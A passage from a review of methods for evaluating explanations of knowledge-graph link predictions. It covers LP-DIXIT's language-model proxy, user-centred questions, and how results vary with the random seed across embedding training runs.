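The instructions also affect what the test measures. In Barile and colleagues' published version, the reader has to complete the triple so that it is true, rather than predict the embedding's output. In the 2026 comparison, both tasks have the same answer because all the predictions were correct. Asking for the true triple makes the test resemble Michie's criterion, since the reader has to get the facts right. The test differs in that the reader sees an explanation of the case being tested and never has to apply it to a new one.

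Using only correct predictions also leaves out one of the main reasons a user may want an explanation, which is to know when to reject a prediction. If an embedding gets someone's profession wrong, and the explanation shows that it relied on that person's cause of death, a sensible reader will stop trusting the answer. LP-DIXIT would not count this in the explanation's favor, because it counts only guesses that match the embedding's.

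Whether a language model can replace people in evaluating explanations has to be tested. Barile and colleagues report an "overall agreement" between LP-DIXIT and user evaluations. The significance of that agreement depends on what the users evaluated, and GRAINSACK includes three datasets for checking the agreement.

FR200K contains 12,357 facts about French royal families, with explanations that users rated from 0 to 1 for how intuitive they were. Barile and colleagues convert these ratings into scores of 1, 0 and −1 to compare them with LP-DIXIT's. But an explanation can be intuitive without changing a guess. Someone who already knows that Louis XIII was the father of Louis XIV may find an explanation of that fact intuitive, yet it can't improve her answer. A score of −1 means "not intuitive" in FR200K but "turned a right answer into a wrong one" in LP-DIXIT. The conversion also divides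 the ratings by quantiles, so an explanation can get −1 just because users rated most of the others higher.

FRUNI and FTREE describe invented university students and family trees. A language model can't have read about these people, which removes the problem of prior knowledge. However, no users rated the explanations, which come from the rules that generated the facts. Barile and colleagues assume that all the explanations are valuable. A test that gave every explanation a score of 1 would therefore agree with these datasets perfectly, so the datasets can show whether LP-DIXIT recognises good explanations but not whether it detects bad ones.

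GRAINSACK sensibly reports agreement separately for each score, because overall agreement could be fairly high even if LP-DIXIT identified most of the helpful explanations but few of the harmful ones. Barile and colleagues call LP-DIXIT a proxy. For now, it seems reasonable to use it to choose which methods to test with people, but it can't replace those tests.

### Questions that users ask

Users may want to do more than guess the answer. Lonardi and colleagues point out that most explanation methods for knowledge graphs identify which training triples most affect a prediction's score, and by how much. These methods measure a triple's statistical effect on the prediction without regard to what the triple means.

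A scientist's questions are more specific. Lonardi and colleagues give three examples:

- Would the prediction that chemical A produces B rank lower if the training data had not included a reaction between A and C?
- If the model had trained only on an interaction between two proteins, would it still rank a certain enzyme activation first?
- Would a newly recorded interaction between two drugs raise the score of a predicted treatment?

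A necessary explanation can answer the first question, but only if it includes the reaction between A and C, because the explanation method selects the facts and the chemist can't specify one. She may be better served if someone deletes that reaction, retrains the model and tells her the new rank, which takes far less computation than searching for the most influential facts.

The second question, whether the protein interaction alone would be sufficient for the model's prediction, is harder to answer. Kelpie's transfer test can't settle it, because the result may depend on everything else in the graph.

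The third is about adding a fact. Lonardi and colleagues propose latent explanations, which are plausible missing triples that would raise or lower a prediction's rank if added to the training data. A probabilistic model of the graph would estimate which triples are plausible. They say that a user should still check whether such an explanation is true and offers any insight. The check is needed because a suggested fact can be false, as with Imagine's suggestion that Milan might be in France.

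Averages are of limited use to these users. A drug researcher may care about one treatment, and she can't judge a method's explanation of it from the method's mean effect on 50 predictions. Lonardi and colleagues recommend looking at which predictions change as well as how many.

Lonardi and colleagues also warn that none of these answers identifies a real-world cause. For example, drug interactions and treatments might appear together in the graph just because researchers study popular drugs more.

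Lonardi and colleagues conclude that people need to evaluate explanations, because otherwise researchers may claim to have explained a prediction that nobody can interpret. This is a stronger requirement than LP-DIXIT's. A chemist could use an explanation to correctly guess the predicted product and still not learn what she wanted to know about the reaction between A and C.

### Equally accurate runs that predict different things

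An explanation that is true of one trained model may also be false of the next. Training an embedding involves random choices, which developers control with a random seed, a number that fixes their sequence. To study how much the seed matters, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models, including TransE, DistMult and ComplEx, on WN18RR, FB15k-237 and CoDEx-S, a small graph from Wikidata. They left out one combination of model and graph that needed too much memory, and trained each of the other 20 five times, changing only the seed.

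The runs were almost identical on the usual measure, mean reciprocal rank. Its standard deviation was 0.003 or less in 16 of the 20 combinations. But this measure depends only on where the correct answer ranks. Suppose one run's top three answers to Ana's query are Catholic, Mormon and Anglican, in order, and another's are Catholic, Buddhist and Jewish. If Catholic is correct, both runs have a reciprocal rank of 1, although their other two answers differ.

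Méroué and colleagues therefore measured the share of top answers that two runs had in common. For most combinations of model and graph, two runs gave the same first answer to at most about 60% of queries. If somebody used each run to fill the gaps in a graph, roughly 40% of the added triples would differ.

The clearest case is RotatE, an embedding that treats relations as rotations, on FB15k-237. Its mean reciprocal rank over five runs was 0.288, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but any two runs shared an average of 4.3 of their top ten answers. For nearly a quarter of the queries, no answer appeared in the top ten of all five runs, and the five runs had the same top ten for only 54 of 40,932 queries.

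TransE was much more stable. Two runs ranked the same answer first for at least 80% of queries and shared nearly eight of their top ten answers. But for 16% of queries on FB15k-237, at most five of the top ten answers appeared in all five runs.

To separate the sources of randomness, Méroué and colleagues also varied the starting vectors, the order of the training triples, the false examples and the dropout (the random switching-off of parts of the model during training) one at a time. Each alone caused about as much instability as all four together. So did training with identical seeds on different types of graphics processor, so a developer who fixes every seed may still get different predictions after switching to another type.

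Choosing more accurate settings for a model doesn't reliably make it more stable. Each model's least accurate settings tended to be unstable, but the most accurate were not consistently more stable than the middling ones. Combining the votes of five runs increased agreement for every model but didn't eliminate the instability, and it takes five times as much training.

The results of Méroué and colleagues affect how explanations should be read, although the study didn't test any. If one run predicts that a drug treats a disease and another, equally accurate run doesn't, an explanation of the first prediction describes only that run. The facts in the explanation are in the graph, but the second run was trained on the same facts and produced a different prediction. A researcher who reads the explanation as a summary of the evidence in the data could pay for a laboratory test of a prediction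 that a run with a different seed would not have made.

Two runs might also give the same answer for different reasons. This is a particular risk for Wehner and colleagues' method, KGEPrisma, which starts from the training triples whose vectors are closest to the prediction's. When Méroué and colleagues compared runs of DistMult on FB15k-237, an entity kept an average of only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours. KGEPrisma could therefore start from rather different triples after each run, although these might still lead it to the same pattern.

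The problem may be smaller for the predictions that researchers usually choose to explain. Méroué and colleagues averaged over all test queries, many of which the models answer badly, whereas tests of explanations tend to use correct answers that rank first. When Lonardi and colleagues removed the facts that CRIAGE selected and retrained ComplEx, 48 of 50 such answers still ranked first. But a scientist who uses link prediction to find new treatments doesn't know which answers are correct, so she can't limit herself to predictions of this kind.

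One precaution is to train the model several times and explain the prediction in each run. If Catholic ranks first for Ana in every run, and removing Ben's religion lowers it each time, the explanation probably reflects a pattern in the data. If the effect appears in only one run, it may be an accident of training. Measuring the effect of a removal properly also requires retraining the model several times without removing anything.

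How much this matters depends on what the user wants to explain. An engineer who has to find out why a deployed model made a bad recommendation needs an explanation of that particular model, even if its training run was unusual. A chemist deciding which reaction to test cares about the evidence in the graph. The AnyBURL explainer may suit her better, since its explanations don't change with the embedding's seed. For the same reason, the engineer can't use it to find out what went wrong in his model.
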